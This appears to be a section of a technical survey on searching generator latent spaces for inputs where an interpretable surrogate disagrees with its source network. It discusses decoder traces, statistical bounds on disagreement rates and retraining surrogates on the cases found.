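Most image generators enlarge a small array of numbers in stages until it fills the picture. The enlargement can leave a faint, regular grid that is hard to see but stands out when one breaks the image down into spatial frequencies. The decoder of a latent diffusion model leaves a subtler trace, which Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, measured by sending images through an autoencoder. (This is a different work from the similarly named *Déjà-VAE*.) A generated image has already come out of a decoder, so another pass changes it very little, while a real photograph changes more. Pandey's score for an image v is

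−log(1 − cos(φ(v), φ(R(v)))),

where R(v) is the copy that the autoencoder returns, φ is the internal response of a large vision network, and cos is the cosine similarity of the two responses. A higher score means that the image barely moved and is more likely to be generated.

The trace is specific to one decoder. The score computed with the generator's own decoder detected 94% to 100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion, while wrongly flagging 5% of real photographs. When the score was computed with near-identical versions of those decoders, it detected only 7% to 42%.

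The trace is also easier to detect in some layers of a network than in others. Pandey trained small classifiers to recognise autoencoder copies of real photographs from the responses of DINOv3, the vision network used in most of these tests. Classifiers that used DINOv3's final layer flagged 50% of the copies, and those that used its middle layers flagged 98%. Given the same image, a surrogate that reads a middle layer might therefore react to a trace that the source network's later layers suppress.

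The denoising stage may leave traces in generated images too. *AEROBLADE* (2024) explains that another detector, DIRE, relies on the idea that a diffusion model can reconstruct generated images more accurately than real ones.

Some additions are part of the picture's content. A prompt leaves most of a picture unspecified, and a text-to-image model tends to fill it in with whatever usually accompanied those words in its training data. A search that starts from "a photograph of a" and a class name will probably begin with the object in its usual setting. A similar stereotype may explain why some faces in Joshi and colleagues' experiment changed apparent gender along with hair colour, even when the classifier's training was unbiased.

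Measured effects on classifiers vary widely. In *ScoreDial*, Tang, Ishii and colleagues (2026) passed 847 real images of tyres, rooms, food and soap through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5. This shifted the images' scores from a model of human ratings by less than 2% of the range on average. *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets* (2023) reports that CIFAR-10 photographs rebuilt by a diffusion model differ from the real ones in FID but are almost the same when used as classifier inputs.

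Chambon and colleagues found a larger effect for one diagnosis. They measured a chest X-ray classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. After they passed the X-rays through the autoencoder once, the classifier's AUC for lung lesions fell from 0.766 to 0.728, while for most other findings it changed by less than 0.01. Only about 77 of the 1,000 X-rays showed a lesion, so part of that drop may be chance.

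The gap was wider for images made from scratch. The same classifier's AUC for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, was 0.877 on real X-rays but 0.984 on 100 X-rays generated by a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model. The model was fine-tuned on five clear examples of the condition and five X-rays without findings, and Chambon and colleagues note that its output lacked variety, so it probably generated textbook cases. Two classifiers that both classify such cases correctly will agree on them, so synthetic images here would make a surrogate look more faithful than it is.

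### How a search exploits a trace

A trace in generated images can have a small average effect and still cause many of the disagreements a search finds. Suppose a trace lowers the surrogate's probability for one of two classes by 0.03 and leaves the source network's probability unchanged. Most labels stay the same, but where both models would have given the class 0.52, the surrogate gives it 0.49 and the labels differ. A random sample contains few such images, whereas a search for disagreement collects them. An optimiser can also move toward codes that strengthen the trace, if that raises the score faster than changing the subject does. The tester could then have a thousand pictures of cats on which the models disagree for reasons unrelated to any feature of cats.

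An experiment by Tang and colleagues shows how a search can raise a score without changing the subject much, although they did not search for disagreements. They trained one model, the regressor, to predict people's ratings of images, such as how slip-resistant a tyre tread looks. They then steered a diffusion model toward requested ratings between 0.1 and 0.9. A second model, the auditor, was trained on the same ratings but used a different vision network and played no part in the steering. One method, MPGD-flow, steers only by the regressor's gradient. Their own method, ScoreDial, also trains the diffusion model to take the requested rating as an input.

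The table shows the average difference between the regressor's final score and the requested score, and how much the auditor's score rose when the requested score rose by 0.8.

| Rated quality | MPGD-flow: regressor's error | MPGD-flow: auditor's rise | ScoreDial: regressor's error | ScoreDial: auditor's rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre slip resistance | 0.003 | −0.021 | 0.013 | 0.285 |
| Complexity of a room | 0.024 | 0.055 | 0.007 | 0.410 |
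| Appeal of food | 0.015 | 0.124 | 0.009 | 0.187 |
| Translucency of soap | 0.013 | 0.078 | 0.007 | 0.452 |

For tyres, MPGD-flow changed the regressor's score by almost exactly the requested 0.8 but left the auditor's unchanged. In effect, it found images on which two models of the same ratings disagree. People's judgments matched the auditor's. When they saw a row of images from each method, they chose ScoreDial's as the clearer progression in 95% of comparisons for tyres and 97% for soap. The auditor is a rough measure, since even ScoreDial's images changed its score by only 0.19 to 0.45, but the gap between the methods is large for every quality except the appeal of food.

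A tester who treated the regressor as a source network and the auditor as its surrogate would have recorded a large disagreement about tyres whose slip resistance had hardly changed. That disagreement would still count against the surrogate's fidelity on those images, but the tester would be wrong to describe it as a disagreement about slip resistance or to expect it on photographs of tyres.

### Passing real images through the decoder

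One check is to run both models on real images before and after encoding and decoding them. Each image's subject stays the same, so new disagreements must come from the encoding and decoding. The following counts are invented for illustration.

| | Models disagree after | Models agree after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree before | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Models agree before | 240 | 9,660 | 9,900 |
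| Total | 320 | 9,680 | 10,000 |

Encoding and decoding the images raises the disagreement rate from 1% to 3.2%. Of the 320 disagreements afterwards, 240 are new, while only 20 of the original ones vanished. If the autoencoder had only nudged borderline images without making disagreement more common, about as many disagreements would have vanished as appeared. The 20 that vanished may depend on details that this decoder cannot reproduce, and a latent search would probably miss others like them.

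The 240 new disagreements could come from a trace that the decoder adds or from detail that the autoencoder removes. Pandey faced the same ambiguity when training detectors, and added a blurred version of each real photograph, with the blur set to give the same PSNR against the original as the autoencoder's copy. A tester can run both models on such blurred images. If 200 of the 240 disagreements also appear after blurring, lost detail explains most of them.

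Tang et al. and Chambon et al. both ran the round trip on one model at a time, so they didn't count disagreements between two models. Tang et al. decided in advance to call the effect negligible if the average shift was under 5% of the range and the scores before and after had a correlation of at least 0.99. All four sets of images met both criteria. For a surrogate, it is safer to count changed labels as well, because a small average shift can still change the labels of borderline images.

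Passing this check does not show that a search's results are sound. Tang and colleagues' regressor scored images almost identically after the round trip, yet MPGD-flow could still reach the desired score with little change in the subject. An optimiser can reach codes that no real image encodes to, so the tester also has to examine the disagreement inputs themselves. One simple test is to resize them slightly and save them again as JPEG files, which lowered the detection rate of Pandey's trained detectors by 19 to 27 percentage points. If the disagreement disappears, a fragile pattern probably caused it, though the tester needs to treat real disagreement images the same way for comparison.

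Any comparison of real and generated images must also use the same size and file format for both. Pandey found that in Chameleon, a benchmark for detecting generated images, every real image is exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of the 11,170 generated images is, so a detector could do well there from the width alone. On another benchmark, Pandey's detector scored 4.4 points above a rival when the real photographs were shrunk to the size of the generated images, but 9.7 points below it when they were cropped to that size.

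### Other generators, real counterparts and random samples

Repeating a search with a second generator shows whether the result depends on the choice of generator. Guo, Schütt and colleagues did this with their face networks and found that which networks were best depended on the generator. DiffGAN's experiments used one GAN for each dataset.

To check for decoder traces, a tester can use a second generator that differs from the first only in its decoder. Stable Diffusion 1.x has an original decoder and a later replacement that works with the same encoder, so the tester can decode one latent code with both. The two pictures should look almost the same but carry different traces. If the models disagree on only one picture, the decoder is a likely cause. This test cannot detect omissions or stereotypes, because both pictures come from the same denoising network. Detecting those requires a generator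 trained on different data.

The most direct way to check whether a disagreement concerns the subject of an image is to find real photographs of that subject. DiG-IN did this by searching a collection of web images, which clearly confirmed some failures but gave little support for others. When no suitable photographs exist, a tester can take some, for example by laying a metal spoon on a wooden table. A few photographs that reproduce the disagreement are enough to show that it does not depend on the generator. If the photographs don't reproduce it, the cause may be a trace left by the generator, or they may lack some feature that the generated images had.

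Comparing the search results with random samples from the same generator separates the effect of the generator from that of the search. Suppose two models disagree on 1% of real images. If they also disagree on about 1% of random samples but on 60% of the images from a search, the search has found disagreements that are rare in ordinary samples. If they instead disagree on 15% of random samples, the generator produces unusual images or traces even without optimisation, and these may also explain many of the search's results.

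Guo, Schütt and colleagues compared random with optimised faces, and Augustin and colleagues recorded two classifiers' probabilities on each image before and after optimisation. The closest equivalent in the DiffGAN experiments is the run that searched for diversity alone. It found far fewer disagreements than the run that searched for divergence alone, but calculating the rate of disagreement also requires the number of images each run generated.

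## What a found disagreement says about an interpretable surrogate

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have searched a latent space for disagreements between an interpretable surrogate and its source network. The experiments with DiffGAN and DiG-IN compared ordinary classifiers, so any claim about how such tools would perform on a surrogate is an extrapolation. The closest work either uses generated inputs to build a surrogate or looks for a surrogate's worst cases without a learned generator.

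### The nearest experiments

ABELE, the method introduced in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020), explains one classification at a time and has all the parts needed to search for disagreements between a surrogate and its source network. It trains an autoencoder along with a discriminator that checks whether a code is plausible. It encodes the image to be explained, and a genetic search produces similar codes, some that decode to images with the same label and some that decode to images with a different one. The classifier labels the decoded images, and a small decision tree, the surrogate, learns to predict those labels from the codes. However, the search only supplies the tree's training data and never looks for codes on which the tree and the classifier differ.

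Guidotti and colleagues compared ABELE's fidelity on the generated images with that of LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple linear model around one input. ABELE's trees matched a random forest better than LIME's models did on all three image collections, while LIME was slightly more faithful to neural networks. These scores cover only images the autoencoder can generate. It encoded each digit in 4 numbers and each colour photograph in 16, and its reconstruction error on unseen colour photographs was more than twice its error on the training photographs (45.1 against 20.3), so a tree could match the classifier on every decoded photograph and still differ from it on the originals.

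The methods that extract one tree for a whole network also generate inputs. In TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik draw each feature independently, which can produce combinations that never occur, such as a child's age with an old person's blood pressure. Bastani and colleagues instead fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training data, which keeps some of the links between features. To choose each split, they draw new inputs that satisfy all the earlier splits on that branch and label them with the source model, so deep branches get as many examples as shallow ones. On three medical datasets with a neural network as the source, their trees had fidelity F1 scores of 0.956, 0.997 and 0.842 on real test data, where 1 is perfect. CART, a standard tree-growing algorithm, scored 0.949, 0.964 and 0.820. Neither group searched for inputs on which the finished tree disagrees with its source model.

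*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searches for the inputs on which three circuits from small language models differ most from the full model. A circuit is a small set of a network's components that, according to the researchers who identified it, performs a particular task. The paper tests each circuit by replacing the output of every component outside it with that component's output on a different prompt, then computing the KL divergence of the circuit's output from the full model's. It does this for every pairing of 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts, which gives a million pairs per task.

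| Task | Average | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives an object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Name the next undocumented parameter of a function | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Complete a range of years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst cases had recognizable patterns. Many of the first circuit's involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that components outside the circuit respond to romantic objects. In the second task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The third circuit did better, since its most likely output matched the full model's even in the ten worst cases.

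The replacement prompts account for part of each gap, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso made the test harder by pairing prompts more freely than the original test data did. Their prompts came from fixed templates, with only eight possible objects in the first task, so the test could not find failures on other objects. A text generator could supply more objects, though it would miss some too.

### How the kind of surrogate changes the search

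When the surrogate is an ordinary decision tree, a search has to work by trial and error, like the genetic search of Aghababaeyan and colleagues. But a tester can use the tree's complete list of leaves, each with explicit conditions. *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes a tool that fits a TREPAN tree to a model, with an average fidelity of about 92%, and then generates inputs for the different paths through the tree. These inputs covered many more paths than random inputs did.

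To find disagreements, a tester could take one leaf at a time and look for an image that reaches it but gets a different label from the source network. Suppose the leaf gives label a and requires pixel i to be at most t_i, for several pixels. The search is then

minimise Σ max(0, G(z)_i − t_i) + f_a(G(z)) over codes z,

where f_a is the source network's probability for a. If a pixel has the value 0.55 and the leaf allows at most 0.40, the image misses that condition by 0.15, and the gradient shows how to change the code to reduce the miss. The tree's output has no gradient, but the distance to a chosen leaf does. Bastani and colleagues' 31-node trees have 16 leaves, so this would take 16 searches. Nobody seems to have tried it.

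Concept-based surrogates can be easier to search. The trees in SurroCBM, by Pan and colleagues, are soft, meaning that each node sends an input down both branches with different weights. The output therefore changes smoothly, and a search can follow its gradient. However, SurroCBM's own decoder would be a poor generator for the search. In the experiment on three-digit images, it generated every image from six concept values, so a search could not control anything those concepts leave out. If the source network responds to stroke thickness and no concept records it, searching with this decoder is unlikely to reveal the disagreement, but a separately trained generator might.

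A concept-based surrogate also helps locate a fault. Suppose the surrogate should judge whether the second and third digits are the same, but it wrongly accepts an image of a 1 and a 5. If its concept values are the usual ones for two 1s, the encoder misread the image. If the values are right for a 1 and a 5, the tree's rule is wrong. This tree uses only two concepts, so Pan and colleagues could plot its rules on a plane. They found that it had split the case of two 5s into two separate areas, which they attribute to how its training started.

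In the simplified transformers that Friedman and colleagues studied, the surrogate shares everything with the source network except one simplified attention step, so any disagreement must start there. They compared which brackets the two models attended to when the source network made mistakes. At shallow nesting, both models tended to attend to brackets two levels too high or too low, but their errors differed beyond a depth of ten, the deepest nesting in training. The surrogate therefore explained the source network's mistakes only at familiar depths. In the Java experiment, the surrogate lost more fidelity on new programming languages for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords, so a search for disagreements should concentrate on those brackets and names.

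Two models can also give the same answer for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* compared eleven language models in pairs, treating each as a possible stand-in for another, on yes-or-no questions about a passage. The median r² between two models' answers, measured by how strongly each favoured yes, was 0.718. When sentences were removed one at a time, the median r² between the resulting changes was only 0.451. None of these models was an interpretable surrogate, but a tester could make the same comparison with one. The search would then maximise the difference between how the surrogate and its source respond to removing the same part of the input. Comparing attention patterns is less useful, because the open models' patterns agreed closely (a median r² of 0.904) but hardly predicted which sentences affected the answers.

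### What one disagreement proves

An input on which the surrogate and the source network disagree proves that they are different functions, and anyone can check it by running both models once. This matters most when the surrogate is supposed to be exact. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that compiles a random forest into a single tree with the same output for every input, so one disagreement would reveal an error in the method or its code. A TREPAN tree that disagrees with its network on 4% to 14% of test examples is already known to differ from it, so the search is useful only if it finds a kind of failure that the test set lacks.

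A claim about a kind of input, such as "the surrogate fails on kitchens with people in them", needs several cases with the feature, similar images without it, and controls for artifacts. DeltaXplainer, a method from *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023), can help find the feature. It runs two models on a set of inputs, labels each input by whether the models agree, and fits a decision tree to the labels. Each leaf that predicts disagreement becomes a rule, such as "age over 60 and income under 20,000". For images, the rules could use concept values or numbers in the latent code.

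Rules that DeltaXplainer derives from search results need testing on new random codes, because the search may have produced many similar images. Suppose the rule is "the second concept is above 1.5", and the models disagree on 40 of 200 new codes that meet this condition but on only 2 of 200 that do not. The rule then describes a real difference between the models, at least on this generator's images.

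A disagreement does not show which model predicts real outcomes more accurately. In Eshbaugh's experiment with house prices, the linear surrogate predicted prices for the richest tenth better than the network did.

### How often the two models disagree

A disagreement rate always refers to some population of inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this explicit by treating an explanation as a surrogate used to answer questions drawn from a stated distribution, with only finite samples to check the answers. A search changes the distribution because it keeps the latent codes that score well, so the share of disagreements among its results does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. To estimate the rate on generated data, a tester must draw codes at random from the latent distribution used to train the generator, keep every image, and count the disagreements. Truncating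 the latent distribution or discarding invalid images changes the population, so a report of the rate should mention either step.

The rate on generated data also limits the rate on real data, though often very loosely. Let P be the distribution of real inputs and Q the distribution of generated ones. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest value of |P(B) − Q(B)| over all sets of inputs B, where P(B) is the probability that a real input falls in B. Let A be the set of inputs on which the source network and the surrogate disagree. The disagreement rates are P(A) on real data and Q(A) on generated data. Since A is one of the sets B,

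|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

If the models disagree on 0.2% of generated images and the total variation distance between the generated and real distributions is 5%, the disagreement rate on real images can be anything from 0 to 5.2%. For example, if the generator reproduces 95% of real images in the right proportions but never produces the other 5%, and the models disagree on all of those, the real rate is 0.95 × 0.2% + 5% = 5.19%. The real rate is 0 if the models disagree only on generated images that never occur in reality.

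A distance of 5% would be very small for an image generator. Any detector of generated images gives a minimum for the distance, because the images it flags also form a set B. Pandey's detector caught at least 94% of the images from several versions of Stable Diffusion and wrongly flagged 5% of real photographs, so the distance for those generators is at least 94% − 5% = 89%. If the disagreement rate on their images were 0.2%, the bound would still allow a rate of 89% or more on real images, so the bound is almost useless here.

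Total variation counts every difference between real and generated images, including traces that neither model responds to. Research on domain adaptation, which studies classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another, offers a narrower distance. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) sets out theory for this problem, and *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) reviews the distance. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of models in a class, between a pair's disagreement rates on the two kinds of data. If the class includes both the source network and the surrogate, their disagreement rates on real and generated images differ by at most this distance.

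The narrower distance is never larger than the total variation distance and can be much smaller when the class contains only simple models. It may still be large when the class includes big neural networks, because some of them could learn to respond to traces the generator leaves in its images. When real images are available, it is easier to run both models on a random sample of them.

### When a search finds nothing

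If a random sample of n images contains no disagreements, the disagreement rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the rule of three). This holds for random samples from a generator as well as for real images. For 10,000 generated images the limit is 0.03%, but it applies only to images from this generator with these settings. Even if the total variation distance between the generated and real image distributions were only 5%, the rate on real images could be as high as 5.03%.

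A similar limit holds for graded measures such as KL divergence. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a formula for the number of random samples needed to bound a high percentile. In its simplest case, the largest of n sampled values is at least as high as the true percentile p with probability 1 − pⁿ. With 10,000 samples and p = 99.97%, that probability is 95%. So if the largest divergence among them is 0.8, a tester can be 95% confident that at least 99.97% of the generator's images have a divergence of 0.8 or less.

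Both limits require independent samples. For their main results, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso conservatively counted their million pairs as 1,000 samples because the pairs reused the same prompts. Neither limit applies to images from a genetic search, because those images are related to one another and selected for their scores.

TREPAN uses similar reasoning when it grows a tree. It turns a node into a leaf once its queries show, with 95% confidence, that the network gives at least 95% of the inputs there the same label. By the rule of three, about 60 identical labels in a row would be enough. The leaf can still be wrong on up to 5% of the inputs that reach it, even on the kind of inputs that TREPAN generated, so a search could find disagreements there.

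An optimised search that finds no disagreements gives no estimate of how often the surrogate and network disagree, since disagreements may lie where it did not look. A tester can learn more from such a result by planting disagreements, for example by changing the label of one leaf in a copy of the decision tree and checking whether the search finds that leaf. If the search finds altered leaves that 1 in 100 random images reach, but misses those that only 1 in 100,000 reach, an empty result on the original tree is weak evidence that rare disagreements are absent. This test is only a rough guide, since changing a leaf's label creates a disagreement throughout the leaf, while real disagreements may occupy a small part of it.

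### Retraining on the cases found

The natural way to repair a surrogate is to add the disagreement inputs to its training data, labeled with the source network's outputs. Pan and colleagues showed that generated data can help, though they used random images rather than disagreements. After the first round of training, they decoded random concept values into images and trained the surrogate further on the source classifiers' answers. Accuracy rose from 88.2% to 94.5% on judging whether two digits were the same and from 51.6% to 73.2% on adding three digits. On two easier tasks it rose by 2.4 and 1.4 percentage points.

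More data cannot fix a surrogate that is too simple. Eshbaugh trained a network to compute x × sin(x) and fitted a straight line to its outputs. The line's R² was about −0.01, no better than predicting the average, and extra cases would only tilt or shift it. Bastani and colleagues prove that their tree, given enough samples, approaches the tree that the same procedure would grow from unlimited data, but that tree has a fixed size and may still differ from the source network. Friedman and colleagues suggest that their surrogates might do better if the data used for simplifying included unfamiliar cases, such as deeper nesting. But they warn that a simplification may drop features that the source network represents only weakly, even when the network needs them on unfamiliar inputs.

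Adding found cases to the training data can distort a small surrogate because they become much more common there than in real use. TREPAN gives priority to the node with the most fidelity to gain. Suppose 20% of real inputs reach one node, where the tree is 90% faithful, so its priority is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Another node handles a rare kind of image, 1 in 10,000, and is always wrong, so its priority is 0.0001. If found cases that reach the second node make up 5% of the new data, its priority rises to 0.05. TREPAN then splits that node next and leaves the disagreement on 2% of real inputs in place. Giving each found case a smaller weight avoids this, but the tester then needs to estimate how common such images are.

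Another option is to leave the surrogate as it is and change its inputs. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) describes ILLUME, a method for tabular data in which the surrogate works on latent codes. When the surrogate disagrees with the source model on a case, ILLUME finds a nearby code to which both models assign the source model's label for that case, then moves the case's code toward it just far enough to restore agreement. This is close to a disagreement search in reverse. It guarantees agreement on cases the source model has already labelled, so the resulting perfect fidelity is not evidence that the surrogate will agree on new cases.

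A repaired surrogate may also learn to match the source network mainly on one generator's images. *Interpretability of Blackbox Machine Learning Models through Dataview Extraction* (2020) compared surrogate training data from a GAN with data from hill climbing, which starts each example from random values and improves it step by step. The GAN's data gave higher fidelity on generated data but covered less of the input space, so the study used several generators to widen the coverage. SurroCBM carries a further risk because Pan and colleagues kept training the decoder together with the surrogate. The decoder could drift toward images that the surrogate already handles well, which would raise fidelity on generated images without improving it on real ones. Freezing the generator during repair prevents this drift.

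To detect such overfitting, a tester should measure the disagreement rate before and after the repair on random images from the same generator, random images from a second generator, and real images. If the rate falls from 2% to 0.3% on the first generator's images but only from 1.5% to 1.4% on real images, most of the repair applies only to that generator. The tester should also rerun the earlier disagreement inputs to check that the surrogate now agrees with the source network on them. The tester should then run a new search, ideally with the second generator, because the cases from the first search are now training data.
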